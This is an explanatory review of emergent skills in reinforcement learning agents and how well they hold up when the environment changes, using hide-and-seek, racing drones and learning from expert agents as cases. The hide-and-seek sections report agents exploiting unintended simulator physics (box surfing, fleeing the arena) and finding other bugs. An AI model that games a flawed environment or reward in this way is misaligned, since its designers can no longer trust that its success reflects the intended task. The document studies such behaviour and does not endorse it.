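# Emergent skills in reinforcement learning agents and robustness to changes in the environment

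## What counts as an emergent skill, and how robustness to change is tested

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Engineers use it to train game players, robots and language models. They usually reward the agent for achieving a goal and leave it to work out how. Agents sometimes pick up skills that nobody asked for, such as using objects as tools, planning ahead, copying a more competent player or changing their gait when a joint stops working. These skills might also help when the environment changes in a way that nobody prepared the agent for, but this is hard to establish because the agents with the most surprising skills have often had the most varied training, which can make an agent robust by itself.

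A small grid world is enough to introduce the vocabulary. Balloch, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *NovGrid*, use a world of squares in which the agent has to fetch a yellow key, open a locked door with it and walk to a green goal square. At each time step the agent receives an observation, such as the squares around it, and chooses an action, such as turning left or picking something up. The rule by which it chooses is its policy, written π, and in most current work the policy is a neural network. Suppose the designers pay a reward of 1 when the agent reaches the goal and 0 at every other step. One attempt, from the starting square to the goal or to a time limit, is an episode, and the sum of the rewards in an episode is its return. Since chance can play a part in both the policy and the world, researchers judge a policy by its average return over many episodes:

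$$J(\pi; E) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]$$

Here $E$ is the environment, $r_t$ the reward at step $t$, $T$ the last step, and $\mathbb{E}$ means "average". Training adjusts the weights of the network so that $J$ goes up. (Many algorithms also multiply later rewards by a discount factor γ a little below 1, which makes a goal worth more the sooner the agent reaches it.)

### When a skill counts as emergent

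An emergent skill is a behaviour or internal ability that training produced without the designers asking for it in any reward term, demonstration or curriculum step. A curriculum is a planned sequence of easier tasks that leads up to the hard one. If an agent needs a key to reach its goal, fetching the key is an emergent skill when the designers reward only arrival at the goal. It no longer counts if they add a reward of 0.1 for touching the key or show the agent recordings of people fetching it. Even simple behaviours can qualify, because the definition depends on what the designers specified and not on how clever the behaviour looks.

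The designers did ask for the key indirectly, because an agent that cannot open the door cannot reach the goal. The same is true of nearly everything that reinforcement learning produces, since training strengthens behaviour that leads to reward, and a skill that never helped to earn any would rarely survive. If usefulness disqualified a skill, there would be almost nothing left to study, so it is probably sensible to treat emergence as a matter of degree. With one locked door, every successful agent will fetch the key, and the designers could have predicted it. A skill is more of a discovery when there were several ways to earn the reward. *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (2017), a study of simulated walkers, has a similar criterion, behaviours "not directly incentivized via the reward function", which still includes skills that the reward encourages indirectly.

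It is harder to decide which skills are emergent when the agent receives a bonus for curiosity or diversity. A curiosity bonus rewards the agent for reaching places it has not yet explored. In *Is Curiosity All You Need?*, Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2021) found that agents under such a bonus develop many behaviours and then lose them, because the bonus keeps shifting to new areas and later learning overwrites earlier behaviours. They saved snapshots of the policy during training and reused them on later tasks. A diversity bonus, such as the one in the DIAYN algorithm, rewards the agent for developing behaviours that a classifier can tell apart. In both cases, the particular movements count as emergent because the designers never specified them, but the variety does not, because the designers rewarded it directly. Likewise, if designers set out to build a large store of gaits so that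 a robot can survive damage by choosing among them, the variety of gaits is not emergent.

Even the absence of any reward does not settle the question. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, studied Single-Goal Contrastive Reinforcement Learning (SGCRL), an algorithm that gives the agent one goal state and no rewards, demonstrations or subgoals. Its agents nevertheless explore effectively until they find the goal. The algorithm learns two sets of vectors: φ(s,a) for a state together with an action, and ψ(s) for a state that might come later. Training pulls φ(s,a) towards the ψ vectors of the states that actually followed. The agent then favours actions for which φ(s,a) lines up with ψ(g), the vector of the goal. On the assumption that φ(s,a) equals the average ψ of the states that follow, Bastankhah and colleagues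 prove that the agent is in effect maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \psi(s_t)^{\top}\psi(g)\right]$$

which is a discounted sum of hidden rewards for visiting states whose vectors resemble the goal's. States along failed attempts lose that resemblance as training continues, and the agent stops going there. Once it has found the goal, the states along the successful path gain resemblance, and the agent repeats the path.

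The exploration could therefore be described as rewarded. It still fits the definition because no designer wrote that reward and it took a proof to find it. Saying that nobody rewarded a behaviour means only that no person specified a reward for it, and something in the algorithm may still have favoured it. Bastankhah and colleagues also reproduced the same pattern of exploration in a tabular version without a neural network, and traced it to the low-rank form of the learned vectors. For this algorithm at least, the emergent behaviour did not depend on a large network.

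### Task generalisation

Task generalisation is the ability to perform tasks absent from training, gained by training on many related tasks. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) formalises it using a context, which is a seed or list of settings that determines which version of the task the agent faces. The context stays fixed during an episode but can change between episodes. Researchers train the agent on one set of contexts and test it on another. Procgen, for example, is OpenAI's suite of arcade-style games with randomly generated levels. Its standard protocol is to train on 200 fixed levels for 25 million steps and then test on the full range of levels. The test is zero-shot, which *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines as allowing no fine-tuning (further training on the new task) or adaptation period.

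Task generalisation is about where an ability works, not how it arose, which is what emergence concerns. The two are easy to confuse because a capable agent tends to show both. An agent rewarded only for reaching the goal, and trained on 200 layouts of the key-and-door world, may learn to look for the key wherever it lies. If it then finds the key in a new layout, its skill is emergent and generalises. An agent trained with the same reward on a single layout may instead learn a fixed route that happens to pass over the key. This skill is also emergent, but it will fail as soon as someone moves the key. If the designers had rewarded the agent for each key, it might find keys in every new layout, but the skill would not be emergent.

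A new layout from the generator used in training is unfamiliar to the agent but still within the range of conditions that training sampled. Conditions outside that range are out of distribution, and most of the interesting claims about robustness concern them. Broader training widens the range, which makes it harder to find a test that is out of distribution. XLand, for example, is a very large family of simulated games, and one of the few environments among the 55 in the survey that vary the states, dynamics, observations and reward.

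### What can change, and when

"The environment changed" can mean many things. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, sort the possibilities by taking a single step of interaction apart. The environment is in a state $s$, the agent receives an observation $o$ and takes an action $a$, the environment moves to a new state $s'$, and a reward $r$ follows. The probability of the whole step factorises into five parts:

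$$p(s,o,a,s',r)=p(s)\,p(o\mid s)\,p(a\mid s,o)\,p(s'\mid s,a)\,p(r\mid s,a,s')$$

From left to right, these are the distribution of starting states, the observation mechanism, the implementation of the policy, the transition dynamics and the reward mechanism. A distributional shift occurs when the rule behind at least one of them changes. For example, if obstacles have always moved one square per step, their movement is part of the same environment, and a shift occurs only if they start to move at random or two squares at a time.

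This scheme has no separate factor for the agent's body or for other agents, but it covers changes in both. A robot with a different arm moves differently in response to the same command, which is a change in dynamics (and also in what the robot looks like at the start). Another agent's new strategy is also a change in dynamics when the world is described from the first agent's point of view.

| What changes | Example in a grid world | Factor in the taxonomy |
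|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Obstacles that stood still begin to move | Transition dynamics |
| Observations | The agent's view arrives shifted by one square | Observation mechanism |
| Layout | The agent starts from the right side and not from the bottom | Starting states |
| Body | The agent can pick up objects two squares away | Transition dynamics |
| Other agents | A second agent begins to take the keys | Transition dynamics, from the first agent's point of view |
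| Reward | Hitting an obstacle costs 1 point where it used to cost 10 | Reward mechanism |

The remaining factor, the policy's implementation, covers cases such as engineers rounding the network's outputs to run it on cheaper hardware. The classification is sometimes odd. For example, Wibowo and colleagues treat a repainted table as a change in starting states and a moved camera as a change in observations, although both alter the pixels the agent receives.

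The main warning from Wibowo and colleagues is that robustness to one kind of change does not establish robustness to another. Part of their evidence comes from RL-ViGen, a published benchmark of visual changes, in which agents learned to control a simulated robot hand under normal conditions and were then tested under altered ones. Under the harder colour changes, agents trained with a method called PIE-G lost about 30% of their training success rate, while those trained with another method, SGQN, lost about 64%. Under the harder camera changes, the PIE-G agents lost about 81% and the SGQN agents about 43%. These percentages are approximate because Wibowo and colleagues had to read the training scores off published curves.

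They found the same unevenness in their own grid world, where they changed one factor at a time after 250 of 400 training episodes and let three standard algorithms keep learning. When the obstacles began to move, DQN got its best score for coping with a change, 0.84 out of 1, and PPO got its worst, 0.39. Each condition had only five runs, which varied a good deal, so the smaller differences do not mean much.

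A larger benchmark supports the warning but also shows its limits. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) implemented 17 algorithms designed for robustness and tested them across 273 configurations of changes. The type of change a method was designed for did not fully predict where it did well, though it was a decent guide for methods that learn by interacting with the environment. Among these, a method built to handle disturbed observations did best on those and also on disturbed actions, while one that varied the physics during training did best on changed physics and also on delayed execution. Neither was designed for the second type of change. Robustness therefore sometimes carries over, but nobody can count on it without testing. Combinations are worse than single changes. When Chen and colleagues applied several changes at once, the two strongest methods both fell below half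 of their normal score.

The timing of a change matters as well as its kind. Wibowo and colleagues distinguish changes between training and evaluation from changes during ongoing interaction, and allow for both together. Changes within a test can also be divided into those made before an episode begins and those made while it is under way. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) does this for robot manipulation, with 22 changes that the experimenters set beforehand and 20 that occur during execution. Some come in matched pairs, and which timing is harder varies between pairs. One robot policy, LingBot-VA, succeeded in 56.7% of attempts when the experimenters had moved the receiving object beforehand, and in 29.2% when it moved during the attempt. For camera changes, the figures were 6.3% beforehand and 60.8% during, so a single score for "a moved camera" would be misleading without the timing. The 17 policies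 in the benchmark are general robot models and not specifically reinforcement learning agents, but there is no obvious reason why timing should not matter for both.

Balloch and colleagues built NovGrid, a software wrapper around the MiniGrid collection of grid worlds, so that experimenters could introduce such changes at a chosen episode. From that episode on, the wrapper builds the world by different rules, but the agent keeps the same set of actions, observations of the same size and shape, and the same reward. NovGrid comes with 11 ready-made changes, which its designers sort partly by their effect on the best solution. A barrier makes the best solution longer, for instance when the door now needs two keys. A shortcut makes it shorter, as when lava becomes harmless to walk on. A delta leaves the length the same, as when the yellow key stops working and the blue one opens the door instead.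 Training continues through the change, but the rules switch only between episodes, so NovGrid as described does not cover changes within an episode, such as a door that changes its lock while the agent is walking towards it.

### Robustness and adaptation

Robustness is how much of its performance a fixed policy keeps when the environment changes. Adaptation is recovery after the change, whether through memory within a trial, a search among stored skills or further training. For example, an agent whose yellow key has stopped working is not robust if it keeps carrying that key to the door until time runs out. If it learns over the next thousand episodes to fetch the blue key, it has adapted. An agent that had always carried both keys to the door would lose no performance and would not need to adapt.

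Robustness and adaptation are harder to separate in agents with memory. Many agents have a recurrent state, a memory that the network carries from one time step to the next. Such an agent could try the yellow key, find that it fails and fetch the blue key within the same episode, without any change to its weights. This behavior is adaptation, and the return that the agent keeps with its weights frozen is a measure of its robustness. The zero-shot survey accepts this kind of agent, provided that all the adjusting happens within one episode.

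An agent can also be robust and still fail to adapt. In *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, Balloch (2024) made the lava in a grid world safe to cross, which opened a shorter path to the goal. Agents using some exploration algorithms found this path and exceeded their earlier performance, while others never found it. An agent that keeps taking the longer path performs as well as before, so a test that measures only drops in performance would miss its failure to adapt.

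In an experiment from the same thesis, Balloch lengthened the thigh of a simulated walker partway through training and compared how well different exploration algorithms recovered. The two best were DIAYN, which has a diversity bonus for varied skills, and NoisyNets, which has no such bonus and adds random noise to the network's weights. The diversity bonus may well have helped the walker recover, but it was not the only thing that could.

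Wibowo and colleagues propose to measure the immediate impact of a change separately from the agent's adaptation to it. The immediate impact is the difference between the last score before the change and the first score after it, before the agent has learned anything from the new conditions. The adaptation score combines average performance before and after the change, performance at the end of the test period, the time to recover and the size of the rebound. The separation is sound, but a poor choice of measurement can easily undermine it. In their experiment, when the observations shifted, DQN's recorded immediate impact was only −0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet its success rate later fell from 0.96 to a low of 0.17. The recorded impact was probably small because the success rate is an average over the preceding 50 episodes, so one new failure can lower it by at most 0.02, however badly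 the change has hurt the agent. A test of robustness therefore needs to run new episodes after the change with the policy frozen.

### The matched comparison

To claim that an emergent skill makes an agent robust, one needs two agents, one with the skill and one without, whose training is otherwise alike. This is a matched comparison. The experimenter freezes both policies and measures each one's average return in the old environment $E$ and in the changed environment $E'$. The quantity to compare is the drop:

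$$\text{drop} = J(E) - J(E')$$

If the skill helps an agent withstand the change, the agent that has it should show a smaller drop in score than the agent that doesn't. Comparing the drops is not enough, though, as the two invented cases in this table show. Scores are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Invented case | Agent | Score in E | Score in E′ | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | With the skill | 90 | 70 | 20 |
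| A | Without the skill | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| B | With the skill | 90 | 50 | 40 |
| B | Without the skill | 60 | 40 | 20 |

In case A, the skilled agent does better on both measures, losing half as many points as the other agent and finishing 30 ahead. In case B, it loses twice as many points, so it is less robust if robustness is measured by the drop. But someone choosing an agent for the changed environment would still choose it, because it scores 50 there and the other agent scores 40. It finishes ahead because its initial lead was larger than the difference between the two drops.

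Results like case B occur in practice. Wibowo and colleagues compiled scores from a driving simulator in which the weather and lighting changed after training. Under the hardest conditions, a method called DrQ lost about 40% of its training score and one called SRM lost about 51%. But SRM still scored higher, falling from about 92 points to 45, while DrQ fell from about 38 to 23. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives, as an extreme case, a policy that acts at random, which will probably show no drop because it is equally bad everywhere. The survey recommends test performance as the main measure, with the drop as a supplement for when people need assurance that an agent in use will behave much as it did in training. Judging whether a skill confers robustness requires both numbers, and it is best to report all four scores.

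Neither case would be evidence about the skill if the skilled agent had also had more varied training. Suppose that in case A the skilled agent trained on 10,000 layouts and the other on 100. The changed environment may then resemble one the skilled agent has already seen. Domain randomisation relies on this effect. Engineers vary a simulator's physical and visual parameters so that the real world is more likely to fall within or near the range the agent has practised on. The extra layouts could account for the smaller drop in case A even if the agent never used its skill in the test. In case B, they could account for the higher final score, and they might also have affected the size of the drop, so the larger drop would not be evidence against the skill.

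This confound is hard to remove because varied training may produce both the skill and the robustness. The 2017 study of simulated walkers attributes the emergence of jumping and crouching to diverse terrain, and it predicts that richer training will also make behaviour more robust. At least two explanations then fit the same scores. Varied training may produce the skill, which then enables the agent to cope with the change, or it may produce the skill and the robustness separately, so that the skill contributes nothing to the robustness. Comparing a broadly trained agent that has the skill with a narrowly trained agent that lacks it cannot distinguish between these explanations, however large the difference in scores.

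Removing the skill while holding the training constant is difficult, and each method has a weakness. Experimenters can repeat the same training with different random seeds and compare runs with and without the skill, but the agents that learned the skill may also have learned everything else better. They can disable the skill in a trained agent, for example by wiping its memory at every step or fixing the tools to the floor, but this may damage more than the skill. They can also change an ingredient of training that the skill depends on while keeping the range of conditions the same, but such an ingredient may not exist. A result that holds under more than one of these methods is much stronger evidence than a result from one alone.

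The rest is ordinary experimental care. Chen and colleagues train each algorithm with five random seeds, freeze it, and run 20 paired test episodes per condition. To compare tasks with different units they rescale the average return $\bar R$ to

$$S = 100\,\frac{\bar R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

where the two reference returns are the same for every method on a task. They also report each robust method's gain over the algorithm it was built on, and this is a matched comparison of a sort, although what it isolates is a training method and not a skill. If learning continues after the change, the experiment needs a further control in which nothing changes, because the agent might have improved anyway. In the grid world of Wibowo and colleagues, PPO's average success rate rose from 0.73 to 0.81 after the experimenters began to round its outputs, which looks like a benefit until one sees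 that PPO without the rounding did better still.

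## Hide-and-seek agents that learned to use tools

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained simulated agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek and rewarded them based only on who could see whom. After hundreds of millions of games, the agents were building shelters, climbing walls with ramps and riding on boxes. The researchers then gave them five new tasks to test whether they had learned anything useful outside the game. The results were mixed, and the tests mostly did not measure robustness.

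### The game

Each game takes place in a simulated arena with randomly generated walls and rooms, 3 to 9 movable boxes and two movable ramps. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers for 240 time steps. The first 96 steps are a preparation phase, in which the seekers cannot move and nobody earns any reward. At each step after that, every hider gets +1 if no seeker can see any of the hiders and −1 otherwise. The seekers get the opposite. The only other reward term is a penalty of 10 for leaving an 18-metre square.

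An agent can move, turn, grab the nearest object in front of it and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. The agents receive the positions and velocities of whatever is within a 135-degree cone in front of them and not hidden behind something else, along with readings from 30 range sensors. They do not receive camera images.

The agents train by self-play, competing against copies of themselves. They all share one set of network weights, but each acts on its own observations and recurrent state. Whenever the hiders or the seekers improve, the other team faces harder games.

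### Six stages of play

At first the seekers learned to chase the hiders, who learned to run away. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders began to build closed shelters during the preparation phase by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them in place. Chasing no longer worked, and after another 75 million episodes the seekers learned to drag a ramp up to the shelter, climb it and jump inside. About 10 million episodes later, the hiders were keeping the ramps out of use by moving them to the edge of the play area and locking them there before building anything.

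At about 380 million episodes in total, the seekers found a use for the locked ramps, although the researchers had expected the progression to end with the previous stage. The seekers brought a box to a ramp, climbed the ramp, stepped onto the box and rode it to the shelter, a move the researchers called box surfing. The hiders responded by locking every box before building their shelter. According to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, this sixth stage came after 458 million games. Even then the hiders' reward kept falling, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock all the boxes.

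(The episode counts are approximate. By the figures above, the hiders were defending against ramps at about 110 million episodes, but Baker and colleagues also report that their default setup took 132.3 million to get that far.)

The researchers call this process an autocurriculum, meaning that competing agents keep setting each other new tasks. The skills still count as emergent because no one planned their sequence. However, the researchers supplied the ramps and the lock action, and they had predicted that the hiders would build forts. Box surfing is a better example of a discovery because it surprised them.

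In a variant of the game, the researchers rewarded seekers for collecting food and penalised hiders for every piece collected. They hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the immobile seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and walled them in with boxes.

### What the stages depended on

When the researchers made training less varied, fewer stages usually emerged. The table shows their results, with the same batch size throughout.

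| Agents per team | Boxes | Box shapes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9 | Random | Random | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9 | Random | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Fixed | None | 2 |

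Varied training clearly helped, but the table does not show that the variety itself was responsible. With random walls, keeping the team size and the boxes constant made no difference. The big losses came when the researchers removed the walls, which reduced variety but also took away building material, so a hider needed more boxes to close itself in. In two of the runs without walls, the hiders just carried boxes around as shields.

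A simpler version of the game also suggests that the layout matters. Its interior walls are fixed, and only the doors change position between episodes. The agents still went through the first four stages, although they could not lock the ramp and pulled it inside the room instead. *AutoDIME* (2022) reports the same sequence in a slightly modified version of this game, with hiders dragging the ramp away after around 40 million episodes.

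A useful experiment would test the agents in the first and third rows of the table in changed arenas. Both agents reached all six stages, but one had more varied training, so comparing them would show how much variety adds to robustness when the skills are roughly the same. Baker and colleagues report no such test.

They did compare competition with intrinsic motivation, the family of methods that includes the curiosity bonus. Their main baseline, count-based exploration, paid the agent

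$$\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{N(S)}}$$

for being in state $S$, where $N(S)$ is the number of visits so far, so that unfamiliar states earned more. The result depended heavily on what counted as a state. When it included only the positions of the boxes, the agent moved them a great deal. When the researchers added rotation and velocity, or used everything that the hide-and-seek agents observe, the boxes moved much less. A more elaborate curiosity method, random network distillation, did only slightly better with the full observations.

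The exploration bonus therefore worked best when a person had chosen which part of the world the agents should explore, whereas competition worked without that choice. Box movement is a crude measure, though, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that such statistics can be ambiguous. What the agents did with the boxes is better evidence. In its own post about the experiment, OpenAI describes the hide-and-seek agents as building shelters and the intrinsically motivated ones as moving objects around with no apparent direction.

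### Five transfer tests

The five new tasks each involved a single agent and used the same actions, observations and types of object as hide-and-seek. The researchers set the parts of the observation about other hiders and the preparation phase to zero.

| Test | What the agent had to do | How hide-and-seek pretraining compared |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes disappear to the left or right behind walls, then report how many went each way | Slightly worse than count-based pretraining |
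| Lock and return | Find a box among six random rooms, lock it and go back to the starting point | Slightly better than both baselines |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order it had to discover, using ramps to cross between rooms without doors | Slightly better than both baselines |
| Construction from blueprint | Place a box on each of one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both baselines |
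| Shelter construction | Enclose a fixed cylinder with three long boxes and five cubic ones | Same final reward as training from scratch, reached slightly more slowly |

Before each test, the researchers reset the last dense layer and the normalisation layer in both the policy network and the value network (which estimates future reward during training). In four tests, they then fine-tuned the agent on the new task. In object counting, they froze the policy and trained only a new classifier that took the agent's recurrent state as input. The blueprint task also needed a new input layer, because hide-and-seek has no marked building sites.

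One baseline was pretrained with count-based exploration, and the other started from random weights. In object counting, the random network stayed frozen too. The researchers ran three seeds per condition, and six for the blueprint task because its results varied more. With so few runs and such small differences, the three wins are fairly weak evidence that hide-and-seek is good preparation for other tasks.

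Shelter construction is the most revealing of the five tasks because it most resembles what the hiders had practised for hundreds of millions of games. But the pretrained agent learned it no better than an agent with no experience of boxes. The resemblance is imperfect, since hiders build around themselves and often use walls, while in this task the agent must build around a cylinder in an empty room. But a general skill for building shelters should transfer despite those differences.

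Baker and colleagues conjecture that the agents reused features but not skills. A feature here is information that the network extracts from its observations, such as where a box is relative to the agent. A skill is a sequence of actions, such as the one that closes off a shelter. The network may have tied its building skill too closely to the circumstances of the game for a little fine-tuning to separate them. OpenAI similarly writes in its post that the agent can evidently move boxes precisely in hide-and-seek, but cannot use this ability elsewhere after a little further training. The conjecture fits the results, but nobody examined the network's internal workings to check it.

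The researchers also ran the same tests on agents saved at each of the six stages. On lock and return, performance rose with every stage, and the final agent did 20% better than the first. They take this as a sign that memory improved during training. On the two construction tasks, scores showed no consistent trend across the stages, and an agent from the first stage, before any tool use, did about as well as the others. On object counting, the first-stage agent did far better than all the baselines and all the later agents. Further training destroyed the ability, much as the curious agents of Groth and colleagues lost behaviours they had once had.

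The comparison between stages is nearly matched, because the agents learned in the same kind of arena and the early ones lack the tool skills. The later agents also had far more training, which should have helped them, yet they were no better at moving boxes into place. This result is stronger evidence against reusable tool skills than the comparison with the two baselines.

These five tests do not show how well a hide-and-seek agent would cope if its own game changed. In each test the agent received a new task, and in four it was also trained further on that task, so the scores mostly reflect how quickly it learned. The fifth, object counting, kept the policy frozen but tested what the agent's memory contained, not how it behaved. Speaking to Quanta Magazine, Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, asked whether such work aims to fit agents to one niche or to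 prepare them for situations they have never experienced.

### Changing the game itself

One experiment in an appendix tests the trained policies in a changed game, without further training. Training had included at most three hiders and nine boxes, and exactly two ramps. Baker and colleagues tried four to six hiders, three or four ramps, and more boxes. The hiders' reward fell gradually with more hiders or ramps, and only slowly with more boxes. All these changes make it harder to build a safe shelter, so the result is some evidence of robustness just outside the range of training.

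Any robustness is hard to attribute to the tool skills because there was no comparison agent without them. The network was also built to take in any number of objects, which probably helped. The hiders' reward depends on how well the seekers cope too, so if an extra ramp hampers both teams equally, the reward may hardly change even though both are playing worse.

Box surfing would be a much harder case. In this simulator, an agent's movement action applies a force to its body whether or not it is touching the ground, so an agent that stands on a box and holds it can move the box too. Suppose the developers corrected this so that an agent could push itself only when its feet were on the floor. Nobody has reported this experiment, but a frozen seeker would probably still take a box to the locked ramp and climb on top, where it would be unable to move the box.

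A seeker saved at the fourth stage would lose no reward from the same correction, because it had never learned to surf. The more advanced seeker would lose the reward it got from surfing, and perhaps more, since it would spend time on the box instead of searching. It might eventually get down and try something else, but the rule never varied in training, so the agent had no reason to learn to check whether a box would move. The hiders would probably lose less reward, because their shelters would still work, though locking all the boxes would become a waste of preparation time.

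Every tool skill in the game depends on some rule. Shelters, for example, would fail if seekers could unlock the hiders' boxes. Box surfing, unlike shelter building, depends on a rule that the designers never intended, that the real world lacks, and that a developer might well remove in the next version of the simulator. Other behaviours had the same weakness, such as hiders fleeing the arena behind a shield of boxes. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected AI behaviour, recounts that after the developers fixed an arena without boundaries, the agents found other bugs, including box surfing. Fixing one bug therefore gives little assurance that the remaining skills don't depend on others.

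### The same game with a pretrained agent

*AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's pretrained model GPT-6 Astra to play hide-and-seek. One hider arranges the scene before one seeker takes its turn. The agents see first-person images, which a neural network generates from the scene's geometry, and they act by writing short Python programs. After each round of five games, the hider and seeker each review their own programs and images and write lessons in a playbook for later rounds. The agents improve through these notes, not through reinforcement learning on the game.

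The hiders were using panels as shelters by the fourth round (at most 20 games), and the seekers were crossing walls with a ramp by the tenth (at most 50). In 2019, these skills took about 25 million and 100 million games. Chi and colleagues rightly warn against treating the ratio between these numbers as a ratio of learning efficiency. The 2019 agents began with random weights and had to discover that objects can block a view, while GPT-6 Astra already had knowledge of objects, tools and geometry from its training on the web and could write programs. Its training data may even have included accounts of the original experiment, which have been online for years. Its main difficulty was turning this knowledge into movements that worked.

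Prior knowledge of this kind could make an agent more robust than the original players. In one game, a seeker's jump from the ramp fell short, so it moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again. An agent that can respond to failure this way might also climb down from a box that did not move. But Chi and colleagues report no box surfing, and they did not change the rules to test how the agents would respond. Each playbook also belongs to a single world, so they did not test whether its lessons carry over to another.

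### Competitive training compared with other training

Other studies of competing agents have come closer to testing robustness. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), a simulated humanoid that had learned sumo wrestling had to stay on its feet in gusts of wind, with no further training. It lasted longer against strong wind than a humanoid trained to walk. This tested a fixed policy under changed dynamics, which the hide-and-seek transfer tests did not do. However, the comparison is unfair because the wrestler had practised keeping its balance while an opponent shoved it, which is similar to being hit by a gust, and the walker had never faced an opponent.

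More recent comparisons keep the task the same. *CoMaTrack* (2026) trained agents to track a moving target, some alone and some against opponents that interfered. Compared with solo training, competitive training raised the success rate from 89.5% to 92.1% and lowered the collision rate from 2.2% to 0.9%. The study attributes the gain to opponents that kept making the task harder, so it may reflect more demanding training rather than any particular skill. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) varied both the environment and the opponents, using a method called MAESTRO. With the same number of training updates, its agent beat specialists in the environments they had trained on exclusively, which it had never seen. This transfer is impressive, but it is evidence for varied training, because the comparison doesn't isolate an emergent skill.

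The most informative case is a study of racing drones. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) rewarded drones mainly for passing gates and completing laps, with more for doing so ahead of an opponent. The drones learned to fly fast and block opponents, although no term in the reward was for either. A drone trained alone with the same reward failed all 50 of its runs on the harder track with obstacles, while one trained against an opponent coped with it. The two policies differed only in whether they trained with an opponent, so competition evidently helped the drone learn the course.

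The researchers tested robustness by flying the drones in the real world without further training. On a track without obstacles, the competitively trained drone's average speed differed from its speed in simulation by 0.43 metres per second, compared with 0.76 for a drone trained alone. The competitively trained drone also crashed less often. Both had trained in the same simulator with the same randomisation, but the solo drone in this comparison had a different reward, based on progress towards the next gate. The smaller gap could therefore be due to the reward, the opponent or both. Pasumarti and colleagues suspect that the opponent acted as a form of domain randomisation. If so, the drone was more robust because its training was more varied, not because of its racing tactics.

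The competitively trained drone had more trouble with unfamiliar opponents. It crashed in all three real races against a drone trained with a different reward, twice when it already had a clear lead. The opponent was a poor racer, but it flew in ways that the other drone had never encountered in training.

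## Agents that learned to take cues from experts

In the hide-and-seek and racing experiments, the other agents were mostly opponents. Other agents can also be a source of information, since an agent in an unfamiliar environment may be able to watch one that knows its way around. In *Multi-agent Social Reinforcement Learning Improves Generalization*, Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020) studied whether agents learn to do this without being rewarded for it. With some help, their agents did, and they continued to do it in environments they had never seen, but they did worse when there was no other agent to watch.

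### A game with a hidden order

Their game, Goal Cycle, takes place on a grid of 13 by 13 squares with obstacles and three goal tiles, all of which change position in every episode. The agent has to keep visiting the goals in a particular order, but the tiles look identical and don't show the order. It earns 1 point for whichever goal it reaches first and 1 point for each later goal in the correct order. It loses 1.5 points for each wrong goal.

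After the first goal, an agent that picks one of the other two at random therefore loses a quarter of a point on average. An agent with memory could make up for one mistake, because the mistake would reveal the order for the rest of the episode. But it first has to discover this strategy, and early in training it mostly learns from the penalties to avoid goals.

Two experts share the grid with the learner. Ndousse and colleagues trained them beforehand, starting with a small penalty and gradually raising it. The experts play for their own rewards and gain nothing by teaching, and the learner gets no reward for the act of copying. The researchers did give the learner a hint about whom to watch by making each agent turn from red towards blue as it collects rewards, and back to red when it makes a mistake.

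### Why an ordinary learner ignores the expert

Ndousse and colleagues explain the difficulty with a key-and-door world like the one in NovGrid. Suppose a novice sees an expert open the door but never reaches the goal itself. A policy-gradient algorithm, one of the standard ways to train a policy, changes the network's weights θ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, R_t$$

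where $R_t$ is the discounted sum of the rewards that came after step $t$. The gradient of the logarithm is the change in the weights that would make action $a_t$ more likely, so the algorithm strengthens each action in proportion to the reward that followed it. In this episode every $R_t$ is zero. The whole sum is then zero too, and seeing the open door changes nothing. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, has much the same problem. Once all its estimates have sunk to zero, it assigns zero to the new state as well.

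The argument simplifies Goal Cycle, where the first goal always gives 1 point and the return is rarely exactly zero. But the agent gets that point whether or not it watches the experts, so the point does very little to reinforce watching them.

The remedy was a second loss, which does not depend on reward. A few extra layers take the network's encoding of the current view, together with the agent's action, and predict the next view $\hat s_{t+1}$. Training then reduces the average error:

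$$L_{\text{aux}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \left| s_{t+1} - \hat s_{t+1} \right|$$

When an expert is in view, a good prediction has to include where the expert will go next. The extra layers share their encoding with the policy, so the policy can use this information about the experts. The loss makes following an expert easier to discover, but only the ordinary reward reinforces it.

Ndousse and colleagues ran five random seeds per condition. Agents trained alone with the prediction loss all learned to stop after one goal, as did agents trained beside experts without the loss. With both the experts and the loss, agents from four of the five seeds scored higher than the experts, probably because a follower can let the agent in front make the mistakes that lose points. An alternative loss, which only trains the network to reconstruct the current view, also helped, though less. Whether the network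 represents the expert at all may therefore matter more than whether it can predict the expert's next move.

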